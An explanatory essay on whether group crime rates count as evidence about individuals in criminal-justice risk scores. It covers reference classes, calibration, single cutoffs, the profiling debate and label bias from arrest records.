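# Group Crime Rates as Evidence About Individual Risk in Algorithmic Decisions

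## What a group crime rate is and how risk systems use it

A group crime rate is the share of a group's members who commit an offence, or whom the police record as committing one, over a stated period. Such rates differ by sex, age and neighbourhood, and in many countries by ethnicity, Indigenous status and nationality too. In 1832 the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet remarked that France filled its prisons more regularly than it kept to its budget. Harcourt (2003), in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*, counts this observation among the origins of the attempt to predict crime. Courts, parole boards and police forces now try to predict crime with formulas that score individuals using records in which the group differences are already present. Statisticians, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether such a difference is evidence about any particular person,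 and whether a public body may act on it.

A group's base rate is the share of the group in which some outcome occurs, such as a burglary, a missed court date or a new arrest within two years. A base rate that comes from police or court files is a recorded rate. It can differ from the rate of actual offending because many crimes never lead to an arrest and some people are arrested without having committed a crime.

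### From a group's rate to one person's probability

In a hypothetical town, group A has 10,000 members and group B has 90,000. In one year, 4 in 1,000 members of A and 1 in 1,000 members of B commit a burglary, which makes 40 burglars in A and 90 in B. A stranger from A is therefore four times as likely to be a burglar as a stranger from B, but the probabilities are only 0.4% and 0.1%. Group A has a tenth of the town's people and almost a third of its burglars (40 of 130), yet 99.6% of its members commit no burglary. Police who searched every member of A would search 9,960 people who had committed no burglary to find the 40 who had. It is easy to mistake one of these figures for another, especially the share of burglars who belong to A (31%) for the share of A who are burglars (0.4%).

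The step from "0.4% of A" to "a 0.4% chance for this member of A" is an actuarial inference, the kind that insurers make. It draws a conclusion about one person from what other people did. Jorgensen (2021) sets out its form in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*: if this person has feature G, and a share x of other people with G turned out to have feature F, then one should be about x confident that this person has F.

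A reference class is the group whose rate is used to estimate an individual's risk, and everybody belongs to many such groups. A member of A may also be a woman, 58 years old, a nurse and a resident of a street with a lot of burglars, and each of those descriptions has its own rate. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle from legal philosophy. A thousand people attend a rodeo, and only 10 of them paid. Ten of those attending are former Boy Scouts, and 9 of the 10 paid. Three are Canadians, and 2 of the 3 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The probability that he didn't pay is 99% based on the rate for all attendees, 33% based on the rate for Canadians and 10% based on the rate for former scouts. Narrowing the class until it fits Alfred exactly doesn't help, because he is then its only member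 and there is no group rate to use. Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* argues that the main alternatives to treating probabilities as frequencies, including treating them as degrees of belief, run into versions of the same problem.

### How a risk score is built

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to have a stated outcome, usually a new arrest. The first one that officials used routinely came from Chicago. In the late 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied the files of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons and compared those who broke the terms of their parole with those who did not. *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (Burgess, 1936), an address to the American Prison Association, describes the method in four steps. The researcher picks some factors, such as previous record, work history, marriage and conduct in prison.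 He checks in many old cases whether each factor is associated with parole violation. He adds up the factors for each man. Then he groups the men by their totals and records how often each group violated parole in what was called an experience table.

Burgess's own version had 21 factors, and a man earned one point for each factor on which people like him had done better than average. Among men with 16 or more points, 1.5% violated parole, compared with 76% of those with 2 to 4 points. Illinois began using tables of this kind in 1933. A sociologist would tell the parole board that inmate A belonged to a group with a violation rate of 1.5%, inmate B to one with 30% and inmate C to one with 85%. Burgess made clear that this did not show whether A would be among the 1.5% who violated parole or the 98.5% who did not, and he told his audience that the board should not apply the figures mechanically.

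Harcourt reprints the list of factors, which includes the nationality of the inmate's father, the type of neighbourhood and a "social type" such as hobo, gangster or ne'er-do-well. He also reprints some of the violation rates, which illustrate the reference class problem in real data. Hobos released from the prison at Pontiac violated parole at a rate of 14.3%, compared with 46.8% from Menard and 70.5% from Joliet. For recent immigrants the order was reversed, with 36.8% at Pontiac, 16.7% at Menard and 4.0% at Joliet. Small numbers of inmates probably explain part of the spread. Still, an official asking how risky recent immigrants were would have got opposite answers at Pontiac and Joliet, two prisons in the same state.

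Current tools keep the four steps, but they weight each factor using data, whereas Burgess counted every factor equally. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from a criminal-justice news site, describes the procedure. The developer starts with a large table that has a row for each past defendant and columns for age, number of earlier arrests and so on. The final column records whether police arrested that person again within two years. A fitting procedure finds the weights that come closest to reproducing the final column, and the developer then applies those weights to new people. The inputs include fixed facts such as age at first arrest and, in many tools, facts that can change, such as employment or years since the last offence.

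Most of these instruments use long-established statistical methods. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) could identify only one advanced machine-learning system in use for this purpose, at the Pennsylvania parole board. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American tool for decisions before trial, has nine factors. Its weights appear to be multipliers from logistic regression, rounded to whole numbers so that a clerk can add up the points. Logistic regression estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of the outcome. For example, if a past conviction doubles the odds, someone who would otherwise have a 20% chance of a new arrest (odds of 1 to 4) has a 33% chance (odds of 1 to 2).

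A common test of how well the tools sort people pairs someone who went on to have the outcome with someone who did not, and measures how often the tool gave the first person the higher score. Guessing at random would get half of the pairs right. The pretrial tools in one systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite got between 64% and 73% right, which is useful but far from perfect.

### Where police and courts use the scores

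Officials now consult risk scores at nearly every stage of a criminal case. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, count more than 1,000 American counties that use them to help decide bail and pretrial detention, and at least 27 states that use them in sentencing. Parole boards still use them, and prisons and probation services use them to help place prisoners and set levels of supervision. The predicted outcome varies by stage. A judge setting bail wants to know whether the defendant will return to court, which doesn't concern a parole board. The same tool can still move between stages. COMPAS, a commercial product at the centre of the later dispute over fairness, began as software for managing prison and probation caseloads. In all these settings a person makes the final decision, and the evidence Dyevre and Shahvaroughi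 collect suggests that scores have so far changed bail and sentencing decisions only modestly.

Police use prediction earlier, before there is a case, and their place-based systems should be distinguished from person-based ones. A place-based system estimates where and when crime is likely, and a commander sends patrols there. PredPol and HunchLab, which Jorgensen gives as examples, produced such maps for burglary, assault and car theft. A person-based system identifies individuals as likely offenders or likely victims. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, both types appealed because people hoped an algorithm would find patterns that human analysts miss and direct police more objectively than instinct does.

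Person-based systems are in use now. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol programme, uncovered by the Associated Press in 2025, that uses software to search records from automatic licence-plate readers for driving patterns it treats as suspicious and flags those vehicles for a stop. The reference class is people who drive like that. Another system, ELITE, which Palantir built for US immigration officers, blurs the line between place and person. It maps possible targets for deportation and attaches a confidence score to each address. In court papers from 2025, an officer described using it to choose where to carry out a raid. ELITE assesses immigration status, not future crime, but it shows how a list of people becomes a forecast about a neighbourhood. A forecast about a place also becomes suspicion of individuals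 when a patrol follows a crime map to a corner and stops whoever is standing there.

### How group differences get into a system

The most direct way for a risk system to use a group crime rate is to take group membership as an input. Early designers saw nothing odd in this. Clark Tibbitts, Burgess's former research assistant, built a parole tool in 1931 that assigned "black marks" for unfavorable factors, and Stevenson and Cox recount that being Black was one of them. Race was also one of the four factors in California's first parole score. American tools no longer take race as an input, and the law now limits what a state may use. Accounts conflict on whether risk tools use sex. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that they leave gender out, whereas Jorgensen lists sex among the fixed facts they use. Practice varies from tool to tool, so the general claim that they leave it out is too strong.

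Group differences can also enter a risk score through a proxy, a variable that stands in for another. Postcode carries information about race wherever neighbourhoods are racially segregated. Age carries some too, because Black defendants in American data are younger on average than white defendants. If an input predicts arrest and also differs between groups, the scores will differ between groups, even if the model doesn't include group membership and its designers didn't intend the difference.

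Group crime rates can also enter a model through the outcome it is trained to predict, and this route is the easiest to overlook. Judges want to predict new crimes, but the data record new arrests. As The Appeal points out, arrests are usually both a predictor and the outcome being predicted. If police record one group's offences more fully than another's, even a model that predicts arrests perfectly will misjudge offending, an error known as label bias. Removing race from the inputs does not correct this error.

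### Reading a score

Stevenson and Cox open their history by asking what it means to call somebody "high risk", and suggest, for the sake of argument, a 45% chance of a new arrest within a year. A hypothetical court scores 1,000 defendants and labels 200 of them high risk. Within the year, 90 of those 200 (45%) have a new arrest, as do 160 of the 800 labelled low risk. That leaves 750 people with no new arrest, 110 of whom were labelled high risk. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system labelled high risk, here 110 out of 750, or about 15%. The same 110 people make up 55% of the 200 labelled high risk, and much of the argument about fairness is about which of these two totals matters.

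A risk tool is calibrated between groups if people who get the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. For example, men who score 45% are arrested again at the same rate as women who score 45%. Most writers also want that rate to match the score, so that 45% of these people are arrested again. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, writes this as P(Y = 1 | s = r) = r, which means that among people with score r, a share r has outcome Y. Hu warns that a tool calibrated for Black and white defendants may be badly miscalibrated for the young and the old, or for young Black women. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group, because the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong can themselves be defined as a group. Calibration by race therefore doesn't determine what a score means for a given person, such as Alfred, who also belongs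 to other groups.

Someone has to decide whether the label "high risk" begins at a probability of 20%, 35% or 45%. A lower cutoff catches more of the people who will have the outcome but wrongly labels more of those who will not, and data alone cannot settle which error is worse. Readers who see only the label may also guess at the probability behind it. American federal courts have used a pretrial tool with five risk levels, and The Appeal reports research finding that fewer than 20% of defendants at the highest level faced a new charge. Overall accuracy can also mislead when the outcome is rare. In the town with two groups, a model that cleared every member of A would be right 99.6% of the time but would miss every burglar in A.

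### What "evidence" can mean

People who disagree about whether a group rate is evidence are often answering different questions. One is whether knowing a person's group changes the probability at all. Arithmetically, it raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.4% in the invented town.

A fact that shifts a probability on its own may add nothing once other facts are known. Roth and Tolbert give the example of the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black. He was walking through the Cosmos Club in Washington, where he was a member, when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so being Black raised the probability that a man there was an attendant. But every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not, so for anyone who looked at his clothes, his race gave no further evidence about whether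 he was an attendant.

We cannot tell from a frequency alone whether an institution may act on the fact. Jorgensen grants that predicting what someone will do may not insult them, but holds that using the prediction as a ground for harming them needs its own justification. Much depends on what the institution proposes to do. A burglary rate of 0.4% might be reason enough to open a youth club in the district where most members of A live, but it would be a very poor reason to search a single flat there.

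## The case that a group rate is evidence whenever it improves prediction

On one view, a group rate is evidence about an individual if knowing the person's group makes a prediction about them more accurate. A court or police force then needs a good reason to ignore the rate. People who hold this view treat group membership as one fact among many, which doesn't settle anything about the individual and should count only as much as it improves the estimate.

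The view makes two claims, one about what to believe and one about what to do. Many critics accept the first but reject the second, so each needs its own argument.

### Using everything one knows

The claim about belief rests on what philosophers call the principle of total evidence: an estimate of a probability should take account of everything relevant that one knows. Someone who leaves out a relevant fact is in effect treating the person as a random draw from a broader class than the one they know the person belongs to. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, gives the size of the correction. If H is the hypothesis that a person committed an offence and G is the fact that the person belongs to a certain group, then

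P(H | G) = P(H) × P(G | H) / P(G)

The probability that a person is an offender, once their group is known, equals the probability before it was known, multiplied by the group's share of all offenders and divided by its share of the population.

In *Racial Profiling* (2004), Risse and Zeckhauser consider a case in which an eyewitness account makes it 60% likely that a Black man committed a crime, and Black men are 25% of the local population. Any one Black man there is then 60/25 = 2.4 times as likely to be guilty as a person picked at random. In a city of 100,000 people, that raises his probability of guilt from 1 in 100,000 to 2.4 in 100,000, which is real evidence but almost worthless against any individual. If the police had already narrowed the suspects to four equally likely people, one of them a Black man, the same testimony would raise his probability from 25% to 60%. How much a group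 fact matters therefore depends heavily on what else the investigators know.

Under an efficient policy, police search people from every group, but with different probabilities. Risse, a philosopher, and Zeckhauser, an economist, point out that if police searched only the group with the highest rate, everyone else would get a "free crime" and terrorists would recruit from the groups the police ignored. Under an efficient policy, police also use whatever else they can see, and Risse and Zeckhauser call relying on race alone absurd. During the hunt for the Washington sniper in 2002, the authorities expected a white man working alone. The two killers were Black, and they apparently drove through roadblocks with incriminating evidence in the car.

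### Schauer's argument that all prediction generalises

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that looking at the individual also means using statistics, usually without writing them down. He was replying to the common complaint that group rates are statistics, whereas justice requires looking at the individual. *What It Means to Respect Individuality* (Liu and Liang, 2020) quotes his remark that an apparently individualised analysis is "simply an aggregate of stereotypes", and gives the example of hearing one person call another "sweetie". Though it seems direct, this is evidence that the two are a couple only because people who use the word usually are. Similarly, a parole officer who treats a missed appointment as a warning is relying on how other people who missed appointments later behaved.

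Schauer developed the point from a real accident in January 1941, when a bus crowded Betty Smith's car off the road in Winthrop, Massachusetts, at about one in the morning. She could say only that it was a bus. Just one company had a licence to run buses on that route, so the bus was probably that company's, and a civil claim needs only a probability above one half. The courts still refused to let a jury hear her case, because she had no "direct" evidence. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft chapter for Schauer's book on profiling, treats the ruling as one instance of a wider practice of deciding about every member of a class using a trait that is more common in the class but not universal. Laws against keeping pit bulls work this way. According to Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), pit bulls made up only 1% of American dogs between 1983 and 1987 but accounted for 20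 of 28 recorded deaths from dog bites. Schauer accepts that most pit bulls are probably not dangerous at all.

If every method generalises, the choice is between better and worse generalisations. A reviewer of Schauer's finished book, *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, reports that he thought formulas often do better than case-by-case judgment, because people judging individual cases each weigh and discard factors in their own way. Predicting who will reoffend was one of his examples.

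An insurer can account for its uncertainty by charging a risky driver somewhat more. Many public decisions don't allow this kind of adjustment. A police officer can't make a partial stop, as Schauer notes, and a judge has to detain a defendant or release them, so officials will make some errors whichever generalisation they use. Schauer didn't conclude that a probability is always enough to act on. If there is a 70% chance that a defendant committed an assault that carries ten years in prison, hardly anyone thinks the court should impose seven years. A fairly good estimate of guilt isn't enough, because we put such a high value on not punishing the innocent.

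Schauer did not think that every generalisation people use is a good one. He described the New Jersey police's targeting of Black drivers as harassment, because it came from hostility and poor training rather than systematic analysis. He also observed that people overuse race and ethnicity because they are easy to see. In the months after the attacks of September 2001, a flight attendant had more reason to fear a paroled explosives expert who belonged to a militia and had paid cash for a one-way ticket than a young Middle Eastern man, but none of those facts about the explosives expert would have been visible. Schauer thought that in most cases, leaving ethnicity out of airport screening meant that passengers had to arrive 30 minutes earlier, and the public had to decide whether to accept that.

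Schauer's argument is effective against the idea that group rates are statistical while other evidence isn't. It is less effective against objections to particular generalisations on other grounds, such as how they affect the people they describe.

### One threshold for everyone

The best-known application of this view to algorithms is to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using group membership if it helps, and then apply one cutoff to everybody. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) defend this rule by arguing that it treats similarly risky people similarly and that a well-chosen cutoff serves the welfare of every group.

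The cutoff comes from comparing two harms. Suppose a court decides that preventing one violent offence is worth detaining four people who would have done nothing. On this reasoning, detention makes sense only for people whose risk is at least 20%, because at that level one in five detainees would have committed the offence. If a week in jail is as bad for a member of group A as for a member of B, and the offence is as bad whoever commits it, there is no reason for the cutoff to differ between the groups. These are assumptions about values, and someone who thinks that jailing a member of an already heavily policed group does additional harm will not accept them.

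A single cutoff generally produces unequal results. An earlier paper by Corbett-Davies, Goel and co-authors, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), applied one to defendants in Broward County, Florida. A cutoff that detained 30% of all defendants detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. To make those shares equal, a court would have to detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with higher scores. Differences in risk between the groups also produce unequal error rates, which critics regard as a serious fault. Corbett-Davies and Goel think unequal error rates can be expected from any accurate tool when risk is distributed differently across groups.

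Medicine offers a cleaner test, because a laboratory can check whether a patient has the predicted disease. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) compares two models of diabetes risk built from a national health survey of 18,000 Americans, one with race and ethnicity among its inputs and one without. It assumes that patients benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5%. The model without race and ethnicity gave a hypothetical 30-year-old Asian patient a risk of about 1.15%, so a doctor following it would not screen, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that score had diabetes. It gave a hypothetical 40-year-old white patient a risk of 1.9% when the true figure was 1.3%, so that patient would have been screened unnecessarily. Overall, under this model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a screening they stood to benefit from, and about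 9% of white patients would have had an unnecessary one.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that doctors may have good reasons to leave race out, such as guarding against the belief that biology determines racial differences, but they argue that the omission harms patients. The comparison with criminal justice is imperfect, because a high score gets a patient a useful test but may send a defendant to jail.

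### Why leaving out sex can jail women

Sex is the strongest example within criminal justice. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that a woman is usually less likely than a man with a similar record to commit a violent crime later. A score that ignores sex averages the risks of men and women, and so overestimates women's risk.

Suppose that among defendants with a certain record, 50% of men and 30% of women have a new arrest within two years, and that 80% of these defendants are men. A sex-blind model gives all of them a score of 46%. A court that detains everyone above 40% will detain the women, although their actual risk is 30% and the court would release a man with a score of 30%. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, have adopted sex-specific tools to avoid this error.

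The example is powerful because a rule against using sex looks like a protection for women but harms them in this case. Correcting the error does leave some men worse off. Men's score rises from 46% to 50%, so with a cutoff of 48% the court would detain men whom it would otherwise have released. A defender of the view would say that men had been benefiting from a score that overstated women's risk. By the same logic, a race-blind score would overstate the risk of any racial group that reoffended less than others with the same record, but whether such a gap exists is a separate empirical question.

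### What better prediction could do for bail

The most prominent estimate of what accuracy is worth comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2017 working paper by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They used several years of New York City arrest records to train a model to predict which defendants would miss a court date, the risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. The model's inputs were the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, and did not include race, ethnicity or sex.

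Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court, so the researchers estimated those outcomes from released defendants with similar files and checked their results by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's summary, *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, reports that if the model had chosen whom to detain, failures to appear could have fallen by 24.7% and other crime by 11.1%, with the same share of defendants in jail. Alternatively, the city could have detained 42% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. The 24.7% figure refers to failures to appear, though writers often describe it as a 25% fall in crime.

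These are simulations on historical records, in which the model replaces the judge. Real judges see a score before deciding and frequently override it. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, the economist Alex Albright separates an algorithm's prediction from the recommendation that usually comes with it, such as "set money bail", and argues that each may change a judge's decision independently. A court that bought a better model might therefore see much smaller gains than in the simulations.

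The model outperformed judges without using race or sex, so the study is good evidence for relying on accurate predictions but no evidence that adding either variable would improve them. Age is also a group characteristic, and few people object to a model that uses it.

### The innocent members of a higher-rate group

Courts that rely on any imperfect tool will detain some people who would have done nothing, and they will usually detain a larger share of the innocent members of a group with a higher crime rate. In policing, the equivalent is that officers stop an innocent person again and again. Everyone gains from lower crime, so the objection is that innocent members of one group bear these harms for other people's safety.

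Defenders of a single cutoff reply that the alternatives also harm people. A court that raises the cutoff for one group will release people who are more likely to offend, and Risse and Zeckhauser note that most crimes committed by Black Americans have Black victims. But the fact that both approaches cause harm doesn't explain why a particular innocent person should bear some of it.

Risse and Zeckhauser try to identify when that person would have no complaint. According to the Oxford philosopher Mogensen, their article is among the most cited in the field, but its conclusion is unpopular. Mogensen cites a 2004 Gallup poll in which 67% of Americans said that police should never treat race as a sign of crime when choosing which drivers to stop. Risse and Zeckhauser assume that membership of certain racial groups correlates significantly with certain crimes, and that stopping members of those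 groups more often reduces crime by more than any other use of the same money and disruption. They condemn police abuse, and any searching of minorities beyond what is useful, as separate wrongs.

Under those assumptions, Risse and Zeckhauser hold that profiling is justified only if its benefits exceed the harm it adds to what minorities already suffer. They think the added harm is modest. Men aged 15 to 40 rarely take offence when police pay more attention to them than to elderly women, and Risse and Zeckhauser infer that most of the hurt in racial profiling comes from racism elsewhere, which a police stop brings into focus. They call this expressive harm. They conjecture that Black Americans would be only slightly better off if the United States abolished profiling and changed nothing else. Even so, they doubt that drug searches on the New Jersey Turnpike would pass their test, because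 intercepting cars there seems unlikely to reduce drug traffic much.

Risse and Zeckhauser then turn to fairness. Societies often ask some people to give up more than others for a public good. A new runway is loud only for people nearby, and a military draft usually takes only young men. In a society where such burdens roughly even out, and a democratic process gives everyone's interests proper weight, Risse and Zeckhauser think that people who bear one of them have no reasonable complaint. Where that isn't so, they think it would be enough if the burdened group gained more from the extra security than it lost, or if the state compensated everyone it screened but didn't arrest.

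A group can gain on balance while some of its members lose. Elmo Randolph, a Black dentist in New Jersey, said that state troopers had stopped his gold BMW more than fifty times in the 1990s without ever giving him a ticket. Risse and Zeckhauser concede that the benefit to his group can't justify the stops to him, and that only a very urgent need to reduce crime could. They also admit that their argument fails for Arab travellers at airports, who get no special benefit from the extra screening.

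In the main reply, the political philosopher Annabelle Lever (2007) argues that Risse and Zeckhauser underestimate the harm of profiling by attributing so much of it to background racism. Someone who already suffers discrimination finds even a small additional injury harder to bear, so background racism makes profiling harder to justify. She thinks profiling probably also adds to that racism by encouraging people to see crime as Black and by discouraging Black people from living or working in white neighbourhoods. She also disputes the comparison with groups that don't mind attention. White people might not object to being classed as white, but they might well object if police classed them as part of a crime-prone group. Lever would allow profiling only as an extraordinary measure, with special regulation and compensation.

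Her first reply, in 2005, was about who bears the burden of searches. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, she argued that if a search is such a small imposition, police could search people at random, and innocent white people should be as willing to accept this as innocent Black people are supposed to be. Risse and Zeckhauser had considered the related proposal to search everyone, but thought it impossible outside confined places such as airports, and thought governments would do more good by spending the extra money on reducing racism.

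Much of this disagreement is about the size of a harm that neither side has measured. Risse and Zeckhauser rely on thought experiments and acknowledge an empirical gap in their argument, while many of Lever's claims are about what is likely. I put more weight on Randolph's case because both sides accept that he has a complaint. It shows that a policy based on an accurate group rate can still need a further justification for each person it burdens.

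### What the view concedes

Defenders of this position attach two large conditions to it. One is that the data measure the right thing. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that arrest data can suffer from label bias, because police often arrest Black and white Americans at different rates for the same offence, especially a minor one such as drug use. They know of no easy solution. Developers can instead predict arrests for violence, which researchers believe are less distorted. They can also use convictions, as in the 2025 recidivism model from *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts*, but then they miss every crime that did not lead to a conviction.

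With bad measurement, the argument can even support profiling the wrong group. Risse and Zeckhauser cite a newspaper report that Massachusetts police were far more likely to search the cars of Black and Hispanic drivers after a traffic stop, although the white drivers they searched were more likely to face drug charges. They write that if white drivers really were more likely to carry drugs, profiling should target whites.

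The other condition is that group membership adds information to what the decision-maker already has. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that a lender could use neighbourhood default rates, ignore each applicant's income and credit history, and still produce calibrated scores while turning away creditworthy minority applicants. Ignoring that individual information violates the principle of total evidence just as ignoring a relevant group difference does.

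Risse and Zeckhauser illustrate the condition with two isolated neighbourhoods. In the first, 10% of people are criminals, and 80 residents belong to group X and 20 to group Y. In the second, 50% are criminals, and 20 residents belong to X and 80 to Y. Across both neighbourhoods, 42% of Y and 18% of X are criminals. Within each neighbourhood, however, members of X and Y are equally likely to be criminals, so an officer who knows where someone lives learns nothing more from the person's group. They conclude that profiling in such a case is pointless and has no moral justification.

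## The case that arrest records do not measure offending

Defenders of using group crime rates concede that their argument needs data on offending itself. Critics reply that courts and police rarely have such data, because their files record arrests. They argue that two groups' arrest rates can differ even if their members offend equally often, so the difference alone is not evidence about offending.

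### How equal offending produces unequal records

If we leave aside repeat offences and mistaken arrests, a group's recorded rate is the product of two numbers:

recorded rate = offending rate × chance that an offence leads to a record

Suppose that 30% of released defendants in each of two groups commit a new offence within two years. Police patrol the first group's neighbourhoods heavily, and an offence there leads to an arrest 50% of the time. In the second group the chance is 30%. The records will show new arrests for 15% of the first group (0.30 × 0.50) and 9% of the second (0.30 × 0.30). Anyone who reads those figures as offending rates will conclude that the first group reoffends at a rate two-thirds higher than the second, although the two groups reoffend at the same rate.

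A score trained on these records, with group membership or a good proxy for it among the inputs, will average about 15% for the first group and 9% for the second. If each person received their group's average, a court that detained everyone above 10% would jail all of the first group and none of the second. A single cutoff is meant to treat people of similar risk alike, but here it would treat them differently.

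*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) reverses the formula, estimating the number of crimes by dividing arrests by the arrest rate, which is the share of offences that lead to an arrest. In the example, this recovers an offending rate of 30% for both groups. But the calculation requires knowing the arrest rate. The same arrest figures of 15% and 9% would appear if half of all offences led to an arrest in both groups and the groups offended at 30% and 18%. The arrest records would be identical in the two cases, so distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as surveys of crime victims.

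The example is a case of label bias, the term Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) use in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* for any error in measuring the outcome. Some of these errors do little harm. If 40% of offences led to an arrest in every group, arrest rates would understate offending by the same factor everywhere, and a score would still rank people correctly. The errors are harmful when they differ between groups, or between places where different groups live.

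### Why tests on arrest data miss the problem

A tool that predicted every arrest in the example perfectly would label 15% of the first group and 9% of the second as high risk. Checked against arrest records, it would pass any test of calibration and any comparison of error rates between the groups. Yet it would miss half of the offenders in the first group and 70% of those in the second. Real tools make mistakes and may fail some of these tests, but the tests still can't show how far arrests differ from offending. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) points out that a tool can look fair as a predictor of new arrests and be unfair, by the same measures, as a predictor of new offences.

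*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that developers in Britain often call rearrest tools objective because two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record get the same score. This is a good defence only if people with the same record have behaved the same way. British prisons sometimes add police intelligence to the arrest data, which can make the problem worse if the intelligence is also biased.

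Zilka and colleagues tried to measure how much this kind of comparison hides. They calculated scores from four tools, one of them British, for people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. Among people of the same sex and similar age and arrest history, Black people scored higher than white people by 0.5 to 2.8% of a tool's range. The researchers then used national surveys to estimate how many offences had never led to an arrest, and added simulated offences to people's histories. Among people with similar histories after this addition, the gap was between 4.5 and 11%. The size of the increase depends on how the researchers distributed the simulated offences, and nobody can check whether that distribution is accurate. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, found that most tests for bias in effect treat arrest as an unbiased measure of offending,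 and that few researchers have tried to estimate the resulting algorithmic bias.

### When offences go unsolved

Label bias can also make a group look safer than it is. Suppose 30% of one group and 20% of another commit an assault, but police solve only 20% of the first group's assaults and 30% of the second's. Both groups will have a recorded rate of 6%. A score trained on those records will understate the risk in the first group, and if most assaults happen within groups, most of the people harmed by that error will be members of the first group.

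Fogliato and colleagues found that, in police data from 16 American states, assaults and robberies led to arrest less often when the offender was Black. Most of the difference arose because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were Black. They suggest that police may put fewer resources into less serious violence against Black victims, and that people with long experience of over-policing may be less willing to help an investigation. Either explanation could hold in neighbourhoods where police enforce drug and traffic laws heavily, so one group's arrest records can overstate some crimes and understate others.

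This complicates the usual remedy, which is to predict only arrests for violence because officers have less discretion over them. The problem also affects groups not defined by race. Fogliato and colleagues warn that scores may severely underestimate sex offenders' risk of reoffending, because so few of their crimes lead to an arrest.

Even a small difference between groups in the chance that an offence leads to arrest can change whether a tool appears well calibrated. Suppose that among people with the same score, police rearrest 40% of group A and 36% of group B. The tool seems to understate A's risk, and a developer might respond by raising A's scores. But if an offence leads to arrest two-thirds of the time in A and 60% of the time in B, then 60% of each group reoffended and the tool needed no correction. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), an earlier paper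 by Fogliato and two co-authors, presents a method based on this reasoning. An analyst calculates how large the gap in arrest chances would have to be to overturn a finding, then judges whether a gap of that size is plausible. For one sentencing commission's tool, a small gap could explain all of the apparent miscalibration. The method makes few assumptions, so its bounds are wide.

### When more information makes a score worse

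Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that a model trained on arrests can get worse at predicting offending when its developer gives it more information. This challenges the principle that an estimate should take account of everything relevant, which the case for using group rates relied on. Sharad Goel, one of the paper's three authors, also helped to develop the case for a single cutoff.

Their example is neighbourhood. Two people each have two past arrests. One lives where half of offences lead to an arrest, so two arrests suggest about 4 offences. The other lives where a fifth do, so the same record suggests about 10. Past behaviour is only a rough guide, and both people will probably move towards the average. If the first goes on to commit 5 offences and the second 8, the first can expect 2.5 arrests and the second 1.6. A model that uses neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests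 for the first person, and a judge who takes this as a forecast of crime will detain the person who would commit fewer offences.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a general test from this. Let Y be the true outcome (offending), Y′ the recorded one (arrest), Z the feature in question and X the model's other inputs. A developer should leave Z out if

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs.

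In words, among people who are alike on the other inputs, the feature is associated with more arrests but less offending, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the model's prediction changes linearly with Z.

Their formal version of the neighbourhood example puts every variable on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An increase of one standard deviation in either policing or offending raises arrests by 0.4 standard deviations. Past and future offending have a correlation of 0.4, and where someone lives has no effect on how they behave. With past arrests held fixed, the covariance between policing and future arrests is 0.31, and the covariance between policing and future offending is −0.064. Because the signs are opposite, neighbourhood should be left out of the prediction.

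The same formulas apply to a person with an average arrest record whose neighbourhood has policing one standard deviation above average. A model that uses neighbourhood puts this person 0.37 standard deviations above average, but their expected offending is 0.08 standard deviations below average. A model that ignores neighbourhood predicts exactly the average, which is much closer to their expected offending.

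The result depends on neighbourhood having little direct effect on offending. With these numbers, the signs are opposite only if that effect is below about 0.09, less than a quarter of neighbourhood's effect on arrests. Real data can show only one of the two signs, because nobody observes offending directly. For this reason, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate who reoffended among 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county. Leaving out location improved the predictions when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. Including location was better when they assumed a strong enough effect in the other direction.

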